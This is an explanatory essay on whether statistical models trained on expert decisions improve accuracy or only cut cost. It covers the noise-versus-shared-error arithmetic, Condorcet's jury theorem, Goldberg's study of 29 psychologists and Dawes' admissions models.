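# Replacing Human Judgement with Models Trained on Expert Decisions: Better Decisions or Only Cheaper Ones

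## What a model trained on decisions learns, and which errors it can remove

A model of judgement is a statistical model trained to predict what experts would decide. Its makers collect past cases and the experts' decisions on them, fit the model to these pairs, and use its predictions on new cases in place of a person's decision. Psychologists were doing this in the 1960s with short equations fitted to clinicians' diagnoses. More recent developers use neural networks to grade photographs of the retina, score chatbots' answers and predict verdicts.

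Hospitals and courts considering buying such a system usually hear that it learned from thousands of expert decisions and now outperforms the experts. They, and any regulator that must approve the purchase, need to know whether the system will make decisions more accurate or produce much the same decisions faster and at lower cost.

Whether a model "beats the experts" depends on the reference standard, the set of answers counted as correct, which is often just the majority vote of a few experts. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) models an expert's expected accuracy in that case as the probability of agreeing with the majority of similarly trained colleagues. A system that scores 90% on such a test agrees with the majority on nine cases in ten, and the majority may have been wrong on some of those. Having an adjudicator settle the disagreements does not solve the problem,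 since the paper treats the adjudicator's answer as one more expert opinion.

### Decisions or outcomes as training data

Suppose a mortgage lender wants to value houses without sending somebody to look at each one. (The lender and its figures are invented.) It has records of the floor area, age and location of every house it has dealt with. To train a model, it must also give each record a label, which is the answer the model learns to reproduce. The label can be the value that a professional valuer wrote down, which produces a model of judgement, or the price at which the house later sold, which produces an outcome model, one that predicts what happened in the world. Both models take the same inputs and return a sum of money, so a customer who sees only the finished product cannot tell which kind it is.

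The psychologist Robyn Dawes distinguished two kinds of model in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972). An "actuarial" model comes from a regression of the outcome on the predictors, and a "bootstrapping" model comes from a regression of the judges' predictions on the same predictors.

Models are trained on expert decisions mostly because outcome data are missing. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, describes a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who estimates from telephone calls how likely each caller is to attempt suicide. The psychologist learns only occasionally, and unreliably, what happened to the callers, so nobody can fit a model to the outcomes. Goldberg proposed using outcome data where good data exist and modelling the judge only where they don't. When he tested this approach on the diagnoses of 29 clinical psychologists, the models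 of the judges were mostly more accurate than the judges.

It is easy to confuse accuracy, consistency and cost when comparing models with experts. Accuracy is closeness to the correct answer. Consistency is giving the same answer to the same case, regardless of who decides it or when. Cost is the money and time each decision takes. A lender that valued every house at £300,000 would be perfectly consistent at almost no cost, but most of its valuations would be wrong. A model of judgement nearly always improves on people in consistency and cost, because a fixed equation gives the same output for the same inputs and, as Goldberg noted, frees the expert for other work. Whether it improves accuracy depends on what kind of error the experts were making.

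### Noise and shared error

The gap between one valuer's estimate for a house and the eventual sale price has two parts. The first is noise, which is particular to that valuer on that day. A colleague would have given a different figure, and the same valuer might give a different one next week. The second is shared error, which most valuers would make in the same direction on the same kind of house, perhaps because they all trained on the same price guide.

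Write b for the shared error on a given house and e for the individual deviation. The valuer's squared error is then (b + e)² = b² + 2be + e². The deviations average out to zero over valuers and days, so the middle term disappears on average. Averaging b² over all houses gives B², averaging e² gives σ², and one expert's mean squared error is

B² + σ².

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman gave the same equation, bias squared plus noise squared, in Nesterak's interview *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, and said he suspected noise was the larger part in many situations. Because B² averages the squares, errors on different kinds of house do not cancel. Valuers who put every old house £10,000 too low and every new one £10,000 too high have a B of 10 (in thousands of pounds), even if their valuations are right on average across the town.

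Now let a panel of n valuers judge each house independently and take their average. The shared error stays where it was, while the individual deviations partly offset one another, and the panel's error is

B² + σ²/n.

A model trained on many such judgements aims at the panel average. It will miss that average by some amount of its own, because its equation is too simple, or its inputs are too few, or some noise in the labels has survived the training. Call the mean square of this misfit m². Provided that the misfit is unrelated to the shared error, the model's error is

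B² + m².

The two towns below have models of the same quality (m² = 30) but different valuers. The figures are mean squared errors, in thousands of pounds squared.

| | Valuers who disagree a lot (B = 10, σ = 20) | Valuers who share an outdated price guide (B = 30, σ = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| One expert | 500 | 925 |
| Panel of ten | 140 | 902.5 |
| Model of the panel average | 130 | 930 |

In the first town the lender should buy the model. Taking square roots gives a typical error of about £22,000 without the model and about £11,000 with it. The model is slightly more accurate than the panel of ten. A panel of fourteen would be more accurate than the model, but the lender would have to pay fourteen valuers for every house. In the second town the typical error is a little over £30,000 with or without the model, so the model would only reduce the cost.

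B² appears in every line of the comparison, so it cancels out of the differences. The model beats a single expert whenever m² is smaller than σ², and it beats the panel whenever m² is smaller than σ²/n. A vendor can therefore show honestly, on a very large test, that a model outperforms the professionals, but the size of the margin does not indicate how wrong both of them are. An organisation can find its σ without knowing the correct answers, by giving the same cases to several employees, but it cannot find B this way.

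Recent theory on AI models that learn from other AI models gives much the same arithmetic. In "weak-to-strong generalisation" a weaker model labels the training data for a stronger one, and the student is sometimes more accurate than its teacher. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, prove that the student's expected error is at most the teacher's error, minus the gap between student and teacher, plus a remainder. The remainder vanishes when the student settles on the teacher's average answer, in a technical sense of average that takes the trained student as given. A bigger gap means a bigger gain in this result but not in the formula above, because Xu and colleagues measure the gap to the teacher's actual, noisy labels, whereas m² is the gap to the average. A student that reproduced the valuers' average exactly would differ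 from their individual figures by σ². Subtracting σ² from the valuers' error of B² + σ² leaves B², so the whole gain in this example comes from removing noise.

### Votes on yes-or-no questions

Experts often answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a scan shows a tumour or whether a defendant is guilty, rather than estimate numbers. The French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet published the classical theorem on such questions in 1785. If each voter has the same probability of being right, above one half and independently of the others, then a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right rises towards certainty as the group grows. With eleven voters who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 92% of the time. The effect reverses when each voter's probability of being right is below one half. With eleven voters who are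 each right 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 25% of the time.

A model that is trained on many experts' yes-or-no labels and returns the more likely answer behaves roughly like a majority vote of those experts. It gains the accuracy that Condorcet's jury theorem predicts for a majority only if the theorem's assumptions hold, and the doubtful assumption is that the experts judge independently.

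Experts can fail to be independent even if they have never spoken to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* lists the usual common causes as shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and shared circumstances such as noise or heat in the room. If a witness lies convincingly, all twelve jurors tend to go wrong together, even when they vote by secret ballot.

Suppose that all eleven voters misread the same fifth of cases. Each must then be right on 87.5% of the remaining cases to be right 70% of the time overall. The majority is almost never wrong on those remaining cases but always wrong on the misread fifth, so the panel is right just under 80% of the time, compared with 92% for independent voters of the same individual skill. Even a thousand voters would not get past 80%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the general version of this ceiling: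 if voters are independent once the common causes are fixed, and circumstances are helpful more often than misleading, the majority of a very large group is right about as often as circumstances are helpful, plus half of the times when they point neither way.

The overlap between errors does more damage than their number. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026), where the voters are machine-learning models, proves that a consensus is wrong only on cases where at least half of the voters share an error, so many voters can be biased without harm if their biases differ. For the same reason, a second opinion from another AI system may be worth little. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of forecasts by three language models, points out that if the models' errors are correlated, the three function as a single oracle.

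When there are many possible wrong answers, independent errors are spread among them, so experts can be wrong most of the time and still be useful. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a fictional world of facts and invented 100 experts who each knew only 20% of them and held randomly chosen false beliefs about the rest. A small language model trained on what these experts wrote answered more than 80% of questions correctly, but only when set to give its most probable answer. When it drew answers at random in proportion to their probability, its accuracy stayed near the experts' own 20%. The simulation guaranteed that the experts' errors were independent. Abreu and colleagues note that real people often share misconceptions, and a model cannot remove shared errors in this way.

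Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed data from students who had learned to tell cancerous white blood cells from harmless ones. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, and the students knew it, they became reluctant to say "cancer" and missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells. Majority votes of three, five and seven students missed more than a single student did, as Condorcet's mathematics predicts when the average voter is wrong more often than right. When 25% of the cells were cancerous, voting still helped. The participants were students, not pathologists, so the figures do not carry over to a hospital. But the reluctance to report rare things also occurs in radiology and baggage screening, and more votes will not remove it.

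### What has to come from outside

The claim to examine is therefore that modelling can remove noise but cannot remove errors the experts share unless something besides their decisions informs the model. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser made this claim in 1965, in a passage that Goldberg quotes. They expected a model of several judges to correct for the judges' fluctuations and idiosyncrasies, but warned that the model would incorporate any "common misconceptions" about the evidence.

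A second experiment by Epping and colleagues illustrates both halves of the claim. On a commercial platform where amateurs label medical images for prize money, 20% of the cell images were cancerous. When workers answered yes or no, and the practice images with feedback had the same 20% share, individuals missed roughly 35–40% of the cancerous cells. Pooling nine answers per image reduced this to 28%, and a neural network trained on the pooled labels missed 24%. The network did slightly better than its training data, but most of the misses remained. Epping and colleagues take the improvement as a sign that networks may not inherit the whole bias. The network may also have removed some of the noise that remains after pooling nine answers, because it was fitted to hundreds of images.

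The large improvement came from correcting the crowd's pooled probabilities. Other workers gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, and the researchers checked these against the practice images, whose true status they knew. Correcting each worker separately did not help, and the pooled labels still missed more than half of the cancerous cells. But the check also showed that the pooled probabilities were too low. Of the images that the crowd rated between about 29% and 43% likely to be cancerous, around three quarters were. The researchers fitted a two-parameter curve to the known answers and used it to shift the pooled probabilities upwards, which cut the misses to about 9%, with false alarms at about 3%. Networks trained on the corrected labels also had the lowest miss rate among those trained under the 20% feedback. The correction needed information from outside the crowd, but only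 the true status of a few hundred images.

An error shared by all annotators is hard to find from the labels alone, even with methods that estimate which annotators are unreliable and give them less weight. *REALM* (2026) does this while training a language model. With random annotator errors, its average gain for the larger of two models was 10.52%. The gain fell to 5.13% when each annotator's errors followed a fixed pattern, because the pattern partly hid who was unreliable. An error common to all annotators is even harder to detect, because no annotator is free of it and can serve as a comparison. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* describes the same problem in models trained on labels that err more in one direction. The error shifts every prediction, so the predictions alone don't reveal it.

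"Outside" includes not only known answers but also what a network learned from other data before it saw the experts' labels, and any preference for simple rules that its designer built in. Abreu and colleagues describe models that combine one expert's fact with another's to answer a question neither expert could answer, which works only if the model favours simple ways of fitting the facts together. They also describe a case that needs nothing from outside. If experts mostly handle the questions they know about, people with a misconception about a topic contribute few labels on it, and the model learns from those who know better. An error can therefore be common in a profession but rare in the training data, so B should be measured on the decisions the model learned from.

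There are two more reasons not to apply the formula mechanically. The first is that an expert may see things that the model does not. A valuer who walks through a house can smell damp, which the lender's records don't include. If damp and similar features move prices by about £15,000 in either direction, and valuers judge this correctly, leaving them out adds 225 to the model's m². In the first town the model's error rises from 130 to 355, which is still better than one valuer but much worse than ten. In the second town it rises to 1,155, compared with 925 for one valuer, so the lender saves money but gets less accurate valuations.

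Some disagreement is not error. In the interview with Nesterak, Kahneman defined noise as unwanted variability and remarked that nobody wants all film reviewers to be identical. The jury theorems also need an answer that is correct regardless of how people vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the existence of such answers controversial for moral questions, and adds that in politics the question is often badly defined. Voters in a presidential election, for example, may be judging who would best promote the public good or who would best satisfy the citizens' preferences. When people estimate the value of a house, the sale price shows who was right. But if two jurors agree on every fact and still differ over how much a ruined reputation is worth in damages, no later event will show which of them was wrong, and the average that a model returns is a compromise between their values.

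## Twenty-nine psychologists and the equations that imitated them

Goldberg recommended modelling a judge only where outcome data are missing, but he needed cases with known answers to test whether such models were any good. The psychologist Paul Meehl had collected such cases for a study published in 1959. They consisted of the personality-test profiles of 861 psychiatric patients from seven American hospitals and clinics, along with the diagnosis each patient received there. A little under half were diagnosed with psychosis, which roughly means losing touch with reality. The others were diagnosed with neurosis, a term psychiatrists then used for anxiety, obsessions and similar complaints.

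The test was the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long questionnaire with scales such as depression, hysteria and paranoia. Meehl gave 29 clinical psychologists of varying experience only the scores on 11 scales for each patient. They rated every profile on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. The ratings for each clinic's patients had to follow a fixed bell-shaped distribution, so the psychologists could not put everyone in the middle.

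Meehl had picked a task that seemed ill-suited to equations. Clinicians who used the MMPI believed that the two groups differed in the pattern of their scores, so adding up the scores on individual scales ought to work badly.

For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear regression that predicted the psychologist's ratings from the 11 scores. The resulting 11 weights reproduce that person's ratings as closely as a weighted sum can. Goldberg used the diagnoses only after the fitting, to score the psychologists and the equations. He also averaged the 29 ratings of each profile to form a panel rating, and fitted one more equation to these averages.

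He measured accuracy by the correlation between the ratings and the diagnoses, which is 0 when the ratings are useless and rises towards 1 as they separate the two groups better.

### The lens model equation

To work out when an equation should beat the person it imitates, Goldberg used a formula that Ledyard Tucker had published in 1964. It belongs to the "lens model" of the psychologist Egon Brunswik, in which people perceive the world through imperfect cues, as if through a lens. Here the cues are the 11 scores. One regression predicts the diagnoses from them and a second predicts the psychologist's ratings. Each regression splits its target into a predicted part and a leftover, and four numbers describe the result:

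- Re is the correlation between the diagnoses and their predicted part. It measures how well any weighted sum of the scores can do.
- Rs is the correlation between the ratings and their predicted part, and measures how closely the psychologist sticks to a weighted sum.
- G is the correlation between the two predicted parts. It is 1 if the psychologist weights the scores in the same proportions as the best equation does.
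- C is the correlation between the two leftovers. It is positive if the psychologist picks up something true that a weighted sum leaves out.

Now rescale ratings and diagnoses so that each has a variance of 1. The correlation between them is then equal to their covariance. The predicted parts have standard deviations Re and Rs, and the leftovers have √(1 − Re²) and √(1 − Rs²). Regression makes leftovers uncorrelated with the scores, so neither leftover can correlate with the other side's predicted part. Two products remain, and the psychologist's accuracy is

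r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²).

The model of the psychologist consists of the predicted ratings alone. It has no leftover, and it sticks to its weighted sum perfectly, so Rs becomes 1, the second term vanishes, and the model's accuracy is G·Re. Subtracting the psychologist's accuracy from the model's gives the gain from modelling:

Δ = G·Re(1 − Rs) − C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²).

For the typical psychologist (the average of the 29), G was .68, Re was .46, Rs was .77 and C was .08. The first term is .68 × .46 × .23, or about .072. The second is .08 × .89 × .64, or about .046. The difference is about .03, which agrees with the .028 Goldberg reported. The equation had an advantage of .072 from being consistent, but lost more than half of it by leaving out something the psychologist knew. With these values of G, Re and Rs, the psychologist would have been more accurate than the equation if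 C had been above roughly .13.

A psychologist who applied a sound but complicated rule perfectly consistently would still have an Rs below 1, so 1 − Rs does not measure only noise. Ganzach (1998), in *Nonlinear Models in Decision Making*, reanalysed the same data and found part of what the weighted sums had missed. The psychologists gave extra weight to extreme scores, so that one very high score on a psychotic scale and one low one counted for more than two middling ones. Psychologists who relied on this more heavily were more accurate in the part of their judgements that the weighted sums missed (a correlation of .57 across the 29). When Ganzach added that rule, and its counterpart for the neurotic scales, to a formula fitted to other patients' diagnoses, the formula's correlation with the 861 diagnoses rose from .44 to .46, so the psychologists' extra knowledge was real but added little.

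### The ranking

The table gives Goldberg's results for all 861 patients. The right-hand column translates them approximately into how often a randomly drawn psychotic patient would have a higher rating than a randomly drawn neurotic one, assuming that ratings in both groups follow bell curves of equal width. Guessing would score 50.

| | Correlation with diagnosis | Pairs in the right order, out of 100 |
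|---|---|---|
| Best weighted sum of all 11 scores, fitted to these diagnoses | .46 | 77 |
| Five-scale formula built from diagnoses | .44 | 76 |
| Most accurate model of a psychologist | .43 | 75 |
| Most accurate psychologist | .39 | 73 |
| Panel of all 29 | .35 | 70 |
| Model of the panel | .33 | 69 |
| Typical model of a psychologist | .31 | 68 |
| Typical psychologist | .28 | 66 |
| Least accurate model | .16 | 59 |
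| Least accurate psychologist | .14 | 58 |

For 25 of the 29 psychologists (86%), the model was more accurate than the person. For the other four, it was at most .01 less accurate. Its biggest gain over a psychologist was .07.

Goldberg had tested these equations on the same patients whose ratings he used to fit them, which gave the equations an advantage. He therefore repeated the comparison, fitting the equations to some of the patients and testing them on the rest. When he used half of the patients for fitting, 86% of the models still beat their psychologist. The share fell to 79% with 123 patients and 72% with 86 patients. In a separate analysis of one clinic, he used only 33 patients, very few for estimating 11 weights, and the models still won 62% of the comparisons. The method can work with modest amounts of data, but its advantage shrinks as the weights become less certain.

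The models did not have the same success against the panel. The model of the panel scored .33 and the panel .35, and the gap was also .02 on new patients. The lens model equation accounts for this. Averaging 29 people's judgements had already removed most of their inconsistency, and Rs was .89 for the panel instead of .77, so replacing the panel with its model could add only about half as much accuracy. The panel's C was .13, so the replacement could also lose slightly more.

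A rough calculation suggests that the average of two psychologists would match the typical model (.31), and the average of four would match the model of the whole panel (.33). The calculation assumes that all psychologists are equally accurate, with correlation r, and that any two of them correlate with each other by the same amount, ρ. A panel of n then has an accuracy of r√n / √(1 + (n − 1)ρ). An individual accuracy of .28 and a panel accuracy of .35 imply that ρ is about .63. Adding more psychologists soon stops helping, because even an unlimited number would reach only about .35.

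The model needed far less of the clinicians' time than the panel did. The panel made almost 25,000 ratings (29 psychologists × 861 patients). An equation fitted to the panel's ratings of 86 patients needs about 2,500, and it stayed within .02 of the panel on the other 775 patients. It can then score any number of new patients with almost no further effort. Goldberg called the panel "extremely inefficient" and suggested modelling it where clinicians' time is scarce, with no substantial loss compared with the panel and some gain over the typical clinician. He advised using the panel if time is of no great concern or a small increase in accuracy matters a great deal.

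One of the single-judge models scored .43, much better than the panel. But Goldberg could identify it only because he had the diagnoses, and he found no way to identify the best judge without them. How closely a psychologist followed a weighted sum was unrelated to accuracy. Models of psychologists who agreed closely with the panel did about as well as the panel, while models of those who agreed less did either much better or much worse.

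The formula built from diagnoses beat every psychologist, every model of a psychologist and the panel. It is also the simplest entry in the table, since it only adds the scores on three scales and subtracts two others. Dawes later found that equal weights do well in several tasks of this kind. The formula's score doesn't come from tuning weights to the test patients. When Ganzach fitted weights for the same five scales on about 400 other patients, the resulting formula scored .44 on the 861 test patients.

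Goldberg wanted clinicians to let an equation combine the evidence where outcomes are known, and to look for new cues instead. Later evidence supports this view. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl reviewed 136 comparisons of human judgement with formal procedures and found that the formal procedure almost always did as well or better.

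### Inherited misconceptions

Cronbach and Gleser's warning, which Goldberg quotes, was about a plan for assigning people to jobs. Joe Ward and Kathleen Davis had described a system in which a computer receives data about people and the assignments an institution's decision maker gave them, then calculates regression weights that predict those assignments. Each new person is given the assignment the computer predicts. Cronbach and Gleser expected such a system to remove the fluctuations in judges' decisions and, if several judges set the weights, their idiosyncrasies, but not the misconceptions the judges shared.

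All three kinds of error affect Goldberg's figures. Fluctuations lower Rs, and modelling a single psychologist removes them. Mistakes in weighting lower G, which affects the accuracy of both the psychologist and the model, so modelling one person does not remove them. Averaging many people removes the mistakes that differ from person to person. If most of the mistakes had been of this kind, G should have come close to 1 when Goldberg averaged 29 psychologists, but it rose only from .68 to .72.

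The remainder is shared error, which lowered accuracy substantially. With a G of 1, the model of the panel would have scored .46 instead of .33. That gap slightly overstates the loss, because the .46 comes from an equation fitted to the same patients, but the five-scale formula reached .44 without being fitted to them.

*Judgmental Bootstrapping* (Armstrong, 2001) describes a much older example. Around 1917, Hughes asked experts to rate 500 ears of corn, then a customary way to predict the size of the crop. The experts largely agreed with one another, and an equation fitted to their ratings reproduced them closely but had little relation to the actual yield. The experts were putting too much weight on the length of the ear. Hughes did not report how accurate they were, so we can't tell whether the equation did better or worse. Its weights were still useful because they showed the experts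 their mistake.

In another study Armstrong cites, 15 psychiatrists predicted which of 40 patients would become violent. They treated suspiciousness as a warning sign (it correlated .49 with their predictions), but it had no relation to actual assaults (−.03).

A model can even do harm by being more consistent than people. If the judges' rule tends to rank cases in the wrong order, so that G is negative, applying it more consistently makes the results worse. Armstrong's example is peer review at academic journals, where experiments have found reviewers biased against surprising new findings. He remarks that researchers with such findings should hope the reviewers are unreliable.

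### Clinicians' diagnoses as the reference standard

Goldberg scored everyone against the diagnoses on file, which clinicians had made. According to Ganzach, the staff of each clinic relied mainly on the patient's past and present behaviour, and to some extent on psychological tests. The staff had the MMPI results when they diagnosed 469 of the 861 patients, and did not have them for 300. There is no record of whether they had them for the other 92.

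The equations may therefore agree with the reference standard simply because both drew on the same test. Goldberg's table for the separate clinics marks the three where the staff had not seen the test results. The typical model beat the typical psychologist at two of these, by .019 (77 patients) and .104 (42 patients), but lost by .067 at the third (181 patients). Weighted by number of patients, its average loss across the three was about .02. At the three clinics where the staff had the results, the model always won, by an average of about .04.

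Three clinics of each kind are too few to settle anything, and the clinics surely differed in other ways. Still, the main result was weakest in the 300 cleanest cases, which gave the fairest test. Anyone who cites Goldberg for the claim that models beat the clinicians they imitate should add that it did not hold on average in those cases.

The five-scale formula held up better at the same three clinics, scoring .45, .46 and .27, compared with .16, .15 and .20 for the typical psychologist. It also beat the panel at each clinic, though by only .01 at the largest. But its labels were also diagnoses, so strictly speaking it is a model of the treating staff's judgement. It comes close to being an outcome model only because the staff had seen the patients and the 29 psychologists had not. Its lead is evidence for taking labels from people with better information. If the treating staff and the 29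 psychologists shared a misconception, Goldberg's scoring would have counted it as correct.

Douwe Yntema and Warren Torgerson had avoided this problem in an earlier laboratory experiment by inventing the correct answers. They showed six people 180 ellipses of different sizes, shapes and colours, each with a "worth" fixed by a rule. After 11 days of training with feedback, the participants' judgements correlated .84 with the true worth on average, and linear models of their judgements correlated .89, even though the true rule was not linear. So the gain from consistency can't be just an effect of scoring clinicians against clinicians. But people who have heard the right answer after each of almost 2,000 trials are unlikely to have any misconceptions left for a model to copy.

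### Judgemental bootstrapping in other fields

Researchers in several fields independently had the same idea during the 1960s. Armstrong credits Dawes with bringing the studies together in 1971 and with the name "bootstrapping", after the idea of forecasters lifting themselves up by their own bootstraps. Statisticians use that word for an unrelated method of resampling data, so the usual term is now "judgemental bootstrapping".

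*General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models* (Camerer, 1981) makes the general case for bootstrapping. It combines the conditions for success with evidence on how the quantities involved behave in practice, and concludes that bootstrapping will improve judgements slightly "under almost any realistic task conditions". In the terms of the lens model equation, the model outperforms the judge whenever the loss from the judge's inconsistency exceeds the value of whatever the judge knows beyond a weighted sum, which is usually small. Camerer drew the bold conclusion that one may apply the method blindly where nobody has outcome data and be confident of an improvement, though only a slight one.

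Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, gathered figures for 259 judgement tasks from 78 papers. The average judge had an accuracy of .55 and the average model .64, a gain of .09. C averaged just .05, which fits Camerer's argument. Most of the tasks were laboratory experiments, often with two or three cues. The gain was larger for less experienced judges, and smaller where judges could learn or had to work out the cues for themselves. Doctors and loan officers usually have experience and have to work out at least some of the cues, so the average gain probably overstates what an employer could expect from modelling their judgements.

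By Armstrong's count, the models were more accurate than the experts in eight comparisons, less accurate in one and tied in two. He called the gains consistent and substantial. In five of the eleven studies, though, the researchers tested the models on the same cases they had used to build them, which favours the models. One of the ties repeats Goldberg's finding about the panel. Sixteen managers predicted the success of life insurance agents, and models of the individual managers did slightly better than the managers, but a model of their consensus did not improve on their combined forecast. In two studies of graduate admissions, however, the models did beat pooled judgement.

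*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) is the most useful review for this question because it separates experts from novices and leaves out studies in which the judges received feedback. It covers 35 studies and 52 tasks, with 532 experts and 578 novices. The average gain in correlation was .07 (95% confidence interval .01 to .13). For novices it was .12 (.03 to .20). For experts it was .03 (−.07 to .10), the same gain as in Goldberg's study.

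Because the interval includes zero, these studies do not establish that replacing experts with models of themselves improves accuracy on average, but they do not rule out a useful gain. Kaufmann and Wittmann count 42 of the 52 tasks as favouring the model, although six of the gains in their list round to zero at two decimal places, four of them from one study of weather forecasting. Models of loan officers were better than the officers at judging whether companies could repay a loan (by .09 for large firms and .02 for small ones). Models of lie-detector examiners did worse than the examiners (by .06). Models of general practitioners deciding whether to prescribe an antidepressant also did worse than the practitioners (by .05), measured against another expert's opinion.

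Kaufmann and Wittmann argue that .07 is too low, because measurement error weakens every correlation in the underlying studies. After correction, they put the gain at .23, a figure that comes from *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, by Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann. But that figure is the models' corrected accuracy, .62, minus the judges' uncorrected accuracy, .39. Using the judges' corrected accuracy, .45, reduces the gain to .17.

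A gain of .17 would still be large, but the estimate depends heavily on the assumptions behind the correction. In medicine, the correction raises the estimated gain from .01 to .36. Across all fields, novices benefit far more than experts in the uncorrected figures, but experts benefit more once the correction is applied. The corrected figures also estimate what would happen if nobody measured anything with error. A hospital that uses such an equation will enter ordinary, imperfect test results, so the uncorrected figures are a better guide to the gain it can expect.

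Where outcome data exist, there is still a good case for using them. In a study of managers forecasting how many pages of advertising *Time* magazine would sell, models of the managers had smaller errors than the managers themselves, and a model fitted to actual sales was more accurate still. Armstrong, like Goldberg, would model the experts only where outcome data are missing or poor.

### Borrowing a model from somewhere else

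In an intermediate situation, outcomes are missing for the cases at hand but plentiful for similar ones. For example, a chain of shops may have years of sales figures at home but none for the country where it is about to open. Hardy, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed a method for this situation in *Improving out-of-population prediction*. Experts consult a model trained in the old domain and adjust its predictions for the new one, then a second model learns from the adjusted estimates.

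The researchers tried it on 1,440 Americans recruited online, who were not experts. Each participant forecast the average high temperature in every month for three cities, one in the United States, one elsewhere in the northern hemisphere and one in the southern. Half worked unaided. The others could first choose one of 18 large American metropolitan areas and see a curve fitted to its real temperatures. The researchers then fitted a smooth curve to each person's 12 forecasts for each city and used the curve in place of the forecasts.

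Unaided participants were wrong by 16.1 degrees Fahrenheit on average, while those who saw an American city's curve were wrong by 12.7. The smoothing reduced the error by 0.75 degrees for the first group and 0.63 for the second. Seeing real temperatures from the wrong city therefore helped about five times as much as smoothing people's estimates.

The two gains also differed by region. The American model improved forecasts by 4.8 degrees for other American cities but by only 2 degrees for cities in the southern hemisphere, where the seasons are reversed. Smoothing helped most for the southern cities and had no clear effect for American ones. Even with both, forecasts for the southern cities remained the least accurate. Hardy and colleagues had suspected that some participants would not know about the reversal, and smoothing would not correct a forecast that put Sydney's summer in July. The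 tenth of participants who knew most about climate greatly improved the American model's curve when they adjusted it for a southern city. For American cities, where the curve was already close, adjustments by participants as a whole made it worse.

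## Three admissions offices that modelled their own selectors

Goldberg's 29 psychologists rated old files for a study, and no patient's treatment depended on the equations that imitated them. University admissions show more about what happens when an institution models its own staff, because selectors make the same kind of decision hundreds or thousands of times, the university keeps the files, and reading them takes a long time. A psychology department in Oregon, a medical school in London and a computer science department in Texas each built such a model. Oregon was the only place where anyone compared the model with something other than the selectors' own decisions.

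### A graduate committee in Oregon

Dawes sat on the committee that admitted graduate students to the University of Oregon's psychology department. The committee had three numbers for each applicant: a score on the GRE (Graduate Record Examination, a standard American entrance test), an undergraduate grade average, and a rough rating of their undergraduate college. Dawes fitted a regression that predicted the committee's average rating of each applicant from these numbers.

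Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, describes how he checked the result. In spring 1969 the department's teachers rated 111 students who had entered between 1964 and 1967, on a scale from 1 (dropped out in academic difficulty) to 5 (outstanding). On average, between five and six teachers rated each student. These ratings were also opinions, but they drew on two to five years of work that the committee could not have seen. Dawes also defended them on the grounds that teachers' impressions largely determine what job, if any, a graduate gets.

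The committee's ratings correlated .19 with teachers' later ratings of the students, and the model of the committee correlated .25. A regression fitted to the teachers' ratings of half the students and tested on the other half reached .38. The three methods ranked in the same order in Goldberg's study. Squaring the correlations shows that the committee's ratings accounted for about 4% of the variation between students and the regression on teachers' ratings for about 14%. A dean who heard similar figures objected that "twice nothing is nothing". Dawes replied that nobody had shown that the remaining variation was predictable.

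The committee had changed its rating scale from year to year, so Dawes could use its ratings for only 23 of the 111 students. A correlation of .19 in a sample that small is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −.24 to .56.

The comparison also puts the committee at a disadvantage, because the teachers could rate only students the committee had admitted. This problem is known as selective labels, and it arises when outcomes exist only for cases that a past decision allowed to go ahead. The committee had rated nearly all of these students highly, which left little variation in its ratings to correlate with the teachers' ratings. The same problem affects the formulas, but less, because nobody had used them to choose the students.

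### Random weights and equal weights

In 1972, in the paper with Occam's razor in its title, Dawes wrote "I was wrong" about his explanation a year earlier for the success of models like his. He had argued that selectors follow sound principles but apply them badly, because they are tired, bored or have a headache, or because the last few files were unusually strong. On this account, the model does better because it applies the same principles without being affected by these things.

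He had realised that a model of a judge has two possible advantages over the judge: perfect consistency and the judge's own weighting of the evidence. To test whether that weighting helped, he needed formulas that were just as consistent but used weights nobody had chosen. A research assistant put all the variables on a common scale and reversed some where necessary, so that a higher value should always predict a better outcome. A computer then produced 10,000 formulas for each of five data sets, drawing the weights at random and ignoring any minus signs. The table gives the correlations with the true outcome.

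| | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights (average) | Equal weights | Regression on outcomes, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric diagnoses (Goldberg's data) | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| First-year grades at Illinois, predicted by Illinois students | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| The same grades, predicted by Oregon students | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
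| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |
| Worth of ellipses (Yntema and Torgerson's experiment) | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | – |

A model of a judge should beat random formulas if the judge's weights are good. The models clearly did so only for the ellipses, where the participants had practised for 11 days with feedback. For the diagnoses they were ahead by .01. The admissions committee's weights did worse than random ones by .14. The committee's model therefore outperformed the committee because it was consistent, and nearly any other consistent formula using the same three numbers would have done at least as well.

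Selectors who disagree sharply about the weights will still rank most applicants similarly. Suppose one selector counts test scores (X) double and another counts grades (Y) double, and that X and Y are unrelated and each have a variance of 1. The two totals, 2X + Y and X + 2Y, have a covariance of 4 and a variance of 5 each, so they correlate .80. If test scores and grades correlate .5 with each other, as related abilities might, the totals correlate .93. Dawes borrowed the term "flat maximum" for the way accuracy hardly changes as the weights vary near their best values.

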